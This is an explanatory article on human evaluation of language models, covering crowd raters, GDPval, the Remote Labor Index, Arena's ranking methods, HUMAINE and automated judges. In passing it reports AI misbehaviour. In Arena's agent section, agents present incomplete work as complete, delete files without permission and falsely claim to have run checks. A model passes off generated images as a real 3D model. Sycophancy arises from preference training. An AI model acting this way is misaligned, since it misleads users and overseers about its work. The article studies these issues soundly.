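Workers reported errors most often in the cautious responses and least often in the assertive ones. But the researchers found that the cautious responses were the most accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A developer relying on the workers would have concluded that assertiveness made the models more accurate.

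The researchers' percentages appear to come from only about 50 to 60 responses per style, so chance could explain the differences within that column, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Majority voting might explain part of that gap. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four workers' marks by taking the most common answer, which removed any error that only one worker noticed. If they did the same here, individual workers found more errors than the table suggests.

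Workers could have caught some of the errors they missed without outside research. Rereading the request is enough to tell whether a response misrepresents it, yet workers found this fault in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. Confident wording seems to have made workers less likely to check.

Assertive responses also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although this could partly be because good answers sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Meta had trained it on a large amount of human preference data, so Hosking and colleagues suggest that such training may increase assertiveness faster than quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

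### Telling human from machine text

In an earlier paper, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) studied what crowd workers pay attention to when nobody tells them what to look for. They gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five short texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, half written by people and half by one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3.

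Workers correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. With both models, workers said the text was "definitely" human or "definitely" machine in about half of their answers, so they were no less confident when they could no longer tell the difference.

A score of 50% alone doesn't show that the workers read badly, since they would also get it if the texts were equally good, but their explanations are more informative. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% were about content. Workers often cited the same feature to support opposite conclusions. Many also believed that machines wrote ungrammatically or couldn't describe human feelings, which was already untrue of GPT-3.

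Clark and colleagues then tested three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers.

| Training | Pay for the task | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% |
| Three practice texts with explained answers | $1.75 | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one text by a person and one by a machine | $2.25 | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when stories, news and recipes were combined. They also drew workers' attention to content, doubling the share of reasons that concerned it to 50%, but these workers were still wrong nearly half the time.

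The study is still useful as evidence that workers judge form first, even though GPT-3 is long obsolete and developers now rarely need to know whether a text could pass as human. Clark and colleagues recommended moving away from short standalone tasks and towards testing whether a text is useful.

### Length, style and flattery

Raters can see how long a response is before they read it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers preferred longer responses until the responses became repetitive. Length and detail were also the most common likely reason for disagreement between raters in the research on diverging preferences. A longer answer can be more useful, but a rater who doesn't check its extra claims gives it credit for them whether or not they are true.

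Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred these to human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and others attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

Similarly, a user can easily see that a model agrees with them but may not know whether they are right. Research by Sharma and others, also from 2023, found that training a model to please human judges can make it less truthful and more sycophantic. Paid raters may be less vulnerable to flattery when they judge replies to someone else's prompt, since it isn't aimed at them. People who write their own prompts, as on public voting sites, don't have that protection.

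These studies used models that are now years old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining errors are probably harder to find in a short task. In more recent evaluations, researchers have mostly responded by giving raters more time, hiring specialists, or both.

### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have made raters look for errors before giving a score. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each faulty passage and records the error's type, such as a mistranslation or an omission, and its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties. In a common version, the penalty is one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error gets seven penalty points.

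Translators using MQM must identify a fault to mark a translation down, so developers can see what needs fixing. But the work is slow and requires training, and Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about 50% more than plain pairwise choices.

For its 2024 campaign, WMT used a lighter method called error span annotation (ESA). Raters highlight errors and mark each as minor or major, without classifying them by type, then score the translation from 0 to 100. Highlighting makes raters read closely, and the score can record an overall impression that a list of errors would leave out. Zouhar and colleagues' scale, with bands based on how much editing a translation needs, is used in a version of ESA.

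Even professionals mark errors inconsistently, though Song and colleagues' translators did so less when they saw two translations side by side.

### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI gave raters much more time in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Each task came with a finished piece of work by a human expert. Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and they ranked the work and gave written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, about 36 times as long as a CrowdRAG-25 rater spent on a pair.

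The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that a later model had reached 70.9% by December 2025. According to the written reasons, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok also often ignored the reference data or promised a file and didn't deliver it. A rater who never opens the reference files would probably not notice that a model had ignored the data in them.

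Appearance influences ratings even when a specialist spends an hour on the task. Claude came first overall and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate against professionals was 14% for plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5, but Claude's rate was 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides.

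The files come from different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance. Layout is also part of the job when a client orders slides. But appearance clearly mattered to the graders. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its calculations and inspect its files as images. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better calculations.

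Even with more time and expertise, the professionals agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which model had done the work, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

The main drawback is the cost. For each model, OpenAI collected three outputs for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output:

220 tasks × 3 outputs × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons

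At an hour each, that would take one person nearly a year of full-time work, although graders who ranked several outputs at once may have needed less time. Patwardhan and colleagues list this expense among the test's limitations. They offer an automated grader but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

### Would a client accept the work?

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spend less time on each judgment and answer a stricter question. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, including architectural plans, animations and web games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare an AI agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the finished job. Three evaluators, either trained workers or subject specialists, judge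 each project by majority vote.

Raters are allowed up to 20 minutes to judge one agent's work on a project, or 30 minutes to compare two agents. They took 11.4 and 17.4 minutes on average. Judging one agent on every project therefore takes about 137 hours, far less time than the GDPval comparisons take for one model.

The team first tried detailed lists of requirements for each project, but found that work could meet every requirement and still fall below a professional standard. Evaluators now judge the project as a whole and explain their decision in writing. In the 2025 test, they found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and missing or incomplete work in 35.7%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the required eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the same house looked different in different views.

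Mazeika and colleagues take evaluators' 94.4% agreement on whether to accept the work as a sign of high reliability, but it is weak evidence because evaluators rejected almost everything. Even the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The comparisons between agents are more convincing. Evaluators choosing among three options gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and they chose opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases.

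Judging is becoming more important as the pass rate rises. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) says that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

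In one of the 2026 projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Evaluators could see this by opening the 3D file, but a crowd worker choosing between two pictures would have had no way to find out. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which overstated the pass rates of two new models by a factor of two to three.

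Fable 5's picture of its ring design looked much better than those from earlier models, but a close look at the design revealed crude prongs around the stone. So people can still find faults in recent models' work when they have the files, the right software and enough time. Evaluators can miss some faults even then, so Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every submission that evaluators had accepted in the 2025 test.

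### Testing whether the output helps

A more direct test gives people a job to do, lets some of them use the model's output, and compares the results. Errors then count by how much they harm the work, even if nobody notices them when reading. A 2023 study by Si and others, which Hosking and colleagues cite, tested whether explanations from a language model help people check claims. The explanations helped, except that people relied too much on those that were wrong but convincing. A rater asked only to score such an explanation could easily have made the same mistake and given it a high mark.

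Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the practical benefit in GDPval without running such a trial. They considered an expert who asks a model for the work, reviews it, and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the job takes seven hours, a review takes one, and half of the model's attempts are acceptable. With one attempt per job, the average time is

1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours

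This saves two and a half hours only if the expert recognises bad work. A five-minute review would appear to save more time, but it would let through errors that someone else has to correct later.

An employer can also test models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks of its own. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The results apply most directly to Epoch's kind of work, but the people judging the models' output knew what the work was for.

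Tests with users are harder to run than ratings. ARPA gave up timing translators because the results mostly reflected the translators' skill and the software's design. Averaging out such differences takes many participants, each doing a whole job, and they may be hard to find. Clark and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite machine-generated texts to sound more human. Fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the submissions.

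### Where a short task is enough

Defenders of microtasks can reply that many evaluations don't need long, careful study. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is friendlier or easier to read needs a reader's reaction, and an hour of expert study could make that reaction less typical. Even where errors matter, quick choices may give the right ranking. In a study by Song and colleagues, quick choices between translations nearly always favoured the same system as slower error marking, although the people choosing were professional translators rather than crowd workers.

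| Judgment | Who judges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdRAG-25, seven questions about a pair | Crowd workers | 100 seconds |
| Remote Labor Index, accept or reject | Trained workers and specialists | 11.4 minutes |
| Remote Labor Index, compare two agents | Trained workers and specialists | 17.4 minutes |
| GDPval, compare finished work | Professionals in the occupation | Over an hour |

Requesters can't easily tell which qualities a rater will see at a glance. Refusals seem to be one, since Hosking and colleagues' workers agreed closely about them. The workers found repetition in only 3.2% of the responses written in complex language, while the researchers found it in 15.2%, even though repetition seems just as easy to spot. A requester can test each criterion by having specialists recheck a random sample of the crowd's items with no time limit. If they spend ten minutes on each of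 300 responses, the check takes 50 hours. The requester can then use the short task for the criteria on which the crowd and the specialists agree, and pay specialists to judge the rest.

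## Public voting sites and representative samples

Specialists' judgments are expensive, but public voting sites collect judgments for free from anyone who visits. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), visitors write their own requests and then choose between two models' answers, without being told what counts as better.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Chiang and colleagues reported more than 1.5 million votes in a 2024 presentation. By 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

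Unlike a CrowdRAG-25 rater, a visitor to Arena has asked the question and may know what a useful answer would contain. New requests arrive every day, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set, but nobody checks whether the requests are a good test.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests were related to software and AI development. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models. More than 1,000 requests were only greetings, such as "hi there", yet visitors picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% of all votes. Jung and colleagues suspect that visitors were choosing arbitrarily. Some may have sincerely preferred the tone of one greeting, but that preference is of little use to someone choosing a model for legal research.

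The models' ranking also changed with the type of request. Arena now publishes separate rankings for eight groups of occupations, and another for the 5.5% of requests it classifies as expert-level.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena publishes its ranking code and logs changes to its method in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The calculation has four main steps.

1. Remove unsuitable votes, such as those where an answer reveals which model wrote it, and those from people whose voting looks arbitrary.
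2. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes. According to Huang and colleagues, the site counts a tie as half a win for each model.
3. Convert the scores to the Elo scale and shift them all so that an old reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 1,114 points.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each score, and use the intervals to find the best and worst rank each model could have. Arena calls this range the rank spread and shows it beside the model's position.

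The rank spread keeps readers from making too much of small leads. If the intervals of the top three models overlap, the model in first place may have a spread of 1 to 3.

In March 2026, Arena also began collecting votes from its ordinary one-model chats, by turning 10% of them into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

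### Adjusting for length and style

Arena uses the same approach to correct for the influence of length and formatting on voters. Arena extends the Bradley–Terry formula with features of the comparison. With one such feature, the log odds that model A beats model B become

*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ + β × *x*

where *x* is the difference between the two answers in, for example, length, and β is how strongly that difference affects votes. The program estimates β together with the models' scores.

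Suppose A's answers are longer than B's, and A wins 60% of the votes. That gives odds of 1.5 and a lead of 70 Elo points. If the extra length multiplies any model's odds of winning by 1.3, A's odds without it are 1.5 / 1.3 = 1.15, and its lead falls to 25 points.

The adjustment can take away credit that a model deserves, because the votes don't show whether a long answer won through padding or useful information. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the adjustment by default to its leaderboard for search-based answers after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

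Arena accepts that good style is part of a good answer, but says the more serious concern is that style hides errors. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. Automated search agents checked more than two million claims from earlier answers. Answers on the text leaderboard contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Most of the models that visitors liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. The result depends on how well the agents check facts, but it fits the evidence that people miss factual errors in short tasks.

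### Private tests and the best score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the site. Its authors come from universities, a research institute and Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They combined data on two million comparisons and 243 models.

Developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, then publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers found 27 such models from Meta and ten from Google on the site between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

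A company that tests many versions of a model can benefit from luck. If it submits 27 identical copies, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The researchers tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is right, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise.

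The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

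Even after new votes remove the benefit of luck, a developer still benefits from choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best. In a second experiment, the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models ranked between them, although chance could explain part of that gap too. LMArena regards helping developers find their best version as a service to developers and users. That is reasonable if the people who use the model elsewhere want the same things as Arena's visitors.

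*The Leaderboard Illusion* called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit models as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers wanted the site to publish every score and limit how many private models each company could test at a time, for example to three. LMArena kept its policy of publishing scores only for publicly available models, but since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

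### Who receives the votes and requests

Developers can also learn from the requests that visitors send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

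LMArena also disputed the share of data going to open models, which it put at 40.9%. It accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama. But the published paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7% for models that developers had released for download but not made fully open source. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

The researchers tested whether the data gives companies an advantage by training models on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tests. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by an automated judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much from human voters. It does suggest that developers can train a model for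 the kinds of requests Arena receives without making it much better at other tasks.

The researchers also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. If the site stops comparing older models with newer ones, their relative scores depend on indirect comparisons and on old votes, cast when visitors may have asked for different things. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

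### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the site, but people who used the model were puzzled because they thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the leaderboard version, which Meta had "optimized" "for conversationality", differed slightly from the one they could use.

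In a statement on the dispute quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site, and said it would change its rules. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, restrict the leaderboard to models generally available to the public.

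This rule lets people try the model that earned the score, but a company can still tune its public model to please people in short conversations. Arena's voters may have sincerely preferred the customised Maverick, so removing careless or dishonest votes wouldn't have solved the problem.

### When a few votes decide first place

Removing two votes, about 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues found these votes with a program that estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the scores. The recalculation confirms every ranking change the program reports, but the program can miss others.

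These were the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The top two models were nearly tied, so the result is better evidence that first place meant little than that the whole ranking was unreliable. A reader who looked at the models' confidence intervals would probably have reached the same conclusion.

MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons with expert raters and carefully written prompts, was notably less sensitive to lost votes. Huang and colleagues also cite research showing that people can change the top rankings by voting dishonestly.

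### A business paid by the companies it ranks

In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, Constantin (2026) reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, more than tripling since December. The money comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on visitors' judgments. This revenue depends on how much customers use the service and isn't guaranteed to recur.

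Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October, Arena announced another $200 million of investment at a $3.1 billion valuation.

Arena therefore has a reason to keep the companies it ranks happy, but also to rank them fairly, since customers would have little use for a leaderboard nobody trusted. Outsiders can rerun the published code on the votes Arena releases, but these are only a fraction of its data. The released votes don't reveal how an unreleased model scored or whether a company tested 20 versions before choosing one.

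### From votes to completed tasks

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Visitors ask for a finished product, such as a website or a financial analysis, and can keep giving instructions as the agent works. There is no second answer to compare it with. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so that no model gets all the easy jobs, and originally measured five things:

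- whether the visitor marked the task as a success;
- whether the visitor's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when the visitor pointed them out;
- how quickly it recovered from failed computer commands;
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

For each measure, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model, then averages these estimates. By August 13, the ranking covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions, according to Arena (2026).

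Visitors who run a program or open a spreadsheet can find faults that they would miss if they only read a description. But they may still approve work whose faults they don't notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a visitor who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success.

The measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. Until September 30, models could earn credit on the score for fixing mistakes only after making one, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to earn credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October it also began ranking models on failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks.

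### A sample chosen to match the population

Arena's voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so its leaderboard doesn't show whether different kinds of people prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues designed their study, HUMAINE, to find out. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, at £9 an hour, and made sure that 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics were well represented. They then weighted the results to match census data.

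Each participant sent at least three messages to a pair of models. An automated judge warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then compared the models on reasoning and task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they chose an overall winner.

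| | Arena's text leaderboard | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anyone who visits | People recruited in two countries |
| Pay | None | £9 an hour |
| Topic | Visitor's choice | Participant's choice |
| Criteria | None | Four specific questions and one overall |
| Background of voters | Unknown | Age, ethnicity and politics recorded |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the 28 models on all five questions. Other models' ranks varied by question. For example, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style, a difference that a single vote would have hidden. The question on trust, ethics and safety was less useful for distinguishing the models because 65% of its comparisons were ties.

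A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini did better with older participants, and Magistral Medium did better with younger ones. Participants aged 55 and over declared an overall tie more often than those under 35 (12.5% compared with 9.7%).

Some of these shifts probably come from chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model on average. With so few, a win rate has a margin of error of seven or eight points, enough to move a model several places when scores are close. The researchers' statistical model reduces this problem by pulling each group's scores towards the overall scores. Even so, the differences by age are more convincing than the smaller ones by ethnicity and politics.

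Arena's large number of votes can't correct for an unrepresentative group of voters. Suppose 60% of younger people prefer model A and 60% of older people prefer model B. If 70% of voters are young, A wins 54% of the votes, but it would win 50% in a population split equally between young and old. Another million votes from the same mix of people would only make the 54% estimate more precise.

HUMAINE's weighting can correct for an imbalance like this, but only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. People who sign up for paid studies may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, for example by being more comfortable with computers. The study also covers only two countries, and its participants talked to the models because they were paid to, while many of Arena's visitors presumably wanted answers to their questions.

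Prolific has a commercial interest too. Three Prolific employees wrote the HUMAINE paper, which criticises rankings based on volunteers and demonstrates the kind of recruitment the company sells. They have published the dataset, so other researchers can check whether the differences between groups hold up. A developer could use the same approach on a smaller scale by recruiting people like its customers and asking them to bring their own requests.

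## Use alongside benchmarks and automated judges

Developers usually test a new model with both benchmarks and human evaluation. Benchmarks suit work that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, while human judgments suit tone, helpfulness and open-ended writing. Automated judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare outputs in place of a person, do a growing share of the judging.

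Cohere used benchmarks, automated judges and human evaluation to test the model it describes in *Command A* (2025). It tested mathematics with published benchmarks. For business tasks such as summarising a meeting, a program checked simple requirements like the word count, and a panel of language models judged the tone. People then compared the most promising versions of the model with its rivals. Cohere included this last step because, in its view, benchmarks give quick feedback during development but are a poor guide to people's opinion of a model.

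### Human results in model reports

Cohere's raters wrote the test prompts themselves, because rival models might already have been trained on prompts from existing collections. Cohere asked for realistic requests with several requirements, such as a summary of a certain length, and used one of its older models to filter out prompts that were too simple. About 800 remained, of which 350 were general, 300 were about code, and 150 required reasoning and generally undergraduate knowledge of a scientific or technical subject.

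For each prompt, a rater saw Command A's output and a rival's in random order. The rater scored each from 1 ("flawed") to 5 ("perfect"), with the option to label common faults, and then chose between them on a five-step scale that ran from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a tie in the middle. About 65 people contributed to each full comparison with a rival. Cohere counted a tie as half a win and ignored the strength of the preference, which did not change the models' ranking. It published Command A's win rate against five rivals for each of the three kinds of prompt, after the benchmark results.

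*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) follows a similar order, with tables of benchmark scores for general knowledge and school mathematics before charts of human choices. Graders compared responses from Apple's models side by side with responses from other companies' models on 13 kinds of task, including creative writing, summarisation and coding. The charts show the share of prompts on which Apple's model won, tied or lost, separately for American English, English outside the United States and a group of other languages.

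Graders also checked whether a response sounded native to the user's region, which a test of school mathematics can't measure. For example, a response to a British user should say "football" rather than "soccer". But Apple's evaluation section doesn't give the number of prompts or graders, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Product announcements can be even less detailed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* gives three win rates against the older GPT-4o (56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%) just after the results of a benchmark of factual questions. In November 2025, xAI ran blind comparisons on live traffic for two weeks and reported that Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of them against the previous version. Live traffic is useful because the prompts come from real users. However, these comparisons involved only xAI's own models, and the company relied on LMArena's leaderboard to compare itself with its rivals.

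### When people and benchmarks disagree

*Command A* contains a clear case where human and benchmark results diverge. The first three columns of scores come from benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science questions, and the last comes from Cohere's 150 reasoning prompts.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Command A's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 80.0 | 23.3 | 50.8 | – |
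| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.0 | 20.0 | 50.5 | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.9 | 20.0 | 49.0 | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 9.3 | 46.0 | 51.4% |

Llama 3.3 70B came closest to Command A on the benchmarks, but raters liked it least of the three rivals. GPT-4o scored 11.5 points below Command A on MATH but did almost as well with raters. With 150 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 51.4% and 71.7%.

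The benchmark scores depend on whether the final answer is right, while raters see the whole response. Cohere found that people particularly liked how well Command A followed requests for a certain format or style. That could win it comparisons against a model that reasons equally well. The prompts also differed, since few users ask for solutions to competition problems. A user who needs those solutions should give more weight to the benchmarks, especially because raters often miss errors.

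Style training can greatly change human evaluation results. Command A won 41.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o on the reasoning prompts and 30.0% on the code prompts before its last stage of training, which aimed to improve style and match human preferences. After that stage, it won 51.4% and 46.8%. Cohere says human preference improved more in this stage than anything else it measured.

Apple's benchmark results also differed from its human evaluations. Its larger model scored below Meta's Llama 4 Scout on all three benchmarks, with 80.2 against 84.9 on a test of general knowledge, but did better than Scout with human graders.

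Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for a general relationship between benchmark scores and human ratings. They tested four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat on 160 benchmarks. They then paid 2,104 raters to compare the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, using more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison.

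Most benchmark scores rose with human preference, but they had little connection to it for open questions or for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier. For safety, and for prompts meant to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, models that did better on most benchmarks did worse with raters. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

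Four models are too few to establish any of this firmly. They can finish in 24 different orders, so if 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about seven would match a given human ranking perfectly and about seven more would reverse it. The four models also came from one family, and larger versions of a model tend to do better at most things. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores and human preference both improve with size. It is much weaker evidence on whether a benchmark can predict which of two similar models from different companies people will prefer, which is where Cohere's results diverged.

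### How automated judges work and spread

An automated judge gets the same task as a human rater. Its prompt contains the user's request, one or two outputs, the criterion and the permitted answers, and it replies with a score or a choice. At little extra cost, the researcher can swap the two outputs and ask again to check whether the judge's choice depends on their order.

Automated judges, like people, can give different results when they rate responses than when they compare them. Cohere's automated judges rated 70.4% of Command A's responses to risky prompts as safe, compared with 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when a panel of automated judges compared the two models' responses, Claude won only 26.4% of the time. The panel had to pick the safer response or, if both were equally safe, the better one, and Claude often gave a vague refusal where Command A tried to help. Cohere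 found that the panel agreed with human choices 77.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

Of the 3,334 papers that Yang and colleagues studied, less than 1% of those from before 2023 used automated judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an automated judge against people, or about a third of those that used one.

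Across all six years, 433 papers used both automated judges and human raters, and 179 didn't compare the two. About three-quarters of the 179 had people and automated judges assess at least one criterion in common, so their authors probably already had much of the data needed to compare them.

After accounting for the year, conference and type of task, Yang and colleagues found that papers that used an automated judge were 28% more likely to include a human evaluation than papers that didn't use one. They don't conclude that automated judges are simply replacing people. The link could be because researchers who take more care with evaluation tend to use both.

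### How well judges match people

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 language models judge items from 20 datasets, using the human raters' instructions where available. The datasets contain more than 70,000 items, some written by people and some by models. The table shows a few results for GPT-4o, which matched people best on average. The last column shows how well one person's answers matched the combined human answers. The figures for summaries and safety are kappas and the rest are rank correlations, so figures are comparable only within a row.

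| What was judged | GPT-4o and combined human answers | One person and combined human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English-to-German translations (2020) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot replies on set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

For recipes, GPT-4o would have been more useful to a researcher than one of the human raters. For safety, it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced refusals and other invalid replies with random answers, which would pull agreement towards chance level but not below it.

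The models' judgments also agreed more with those of non-experts than with those of experts, and agreed more with people's judgments of human writing than with their judgments of other models' output. The second result is a concern for developers, who want to judge model output. But each comparison involved different datasets, so some tasks may have been easier to judge. The models are from 2024, and the study covered ratings and categories but not pairwise choices.

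Agreement also depends on the criterion. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators read closely, automated judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. This may be partly because nearly all recent models write fluently. If most outputs deserve top marks, people and judges have few real differences to agree on.

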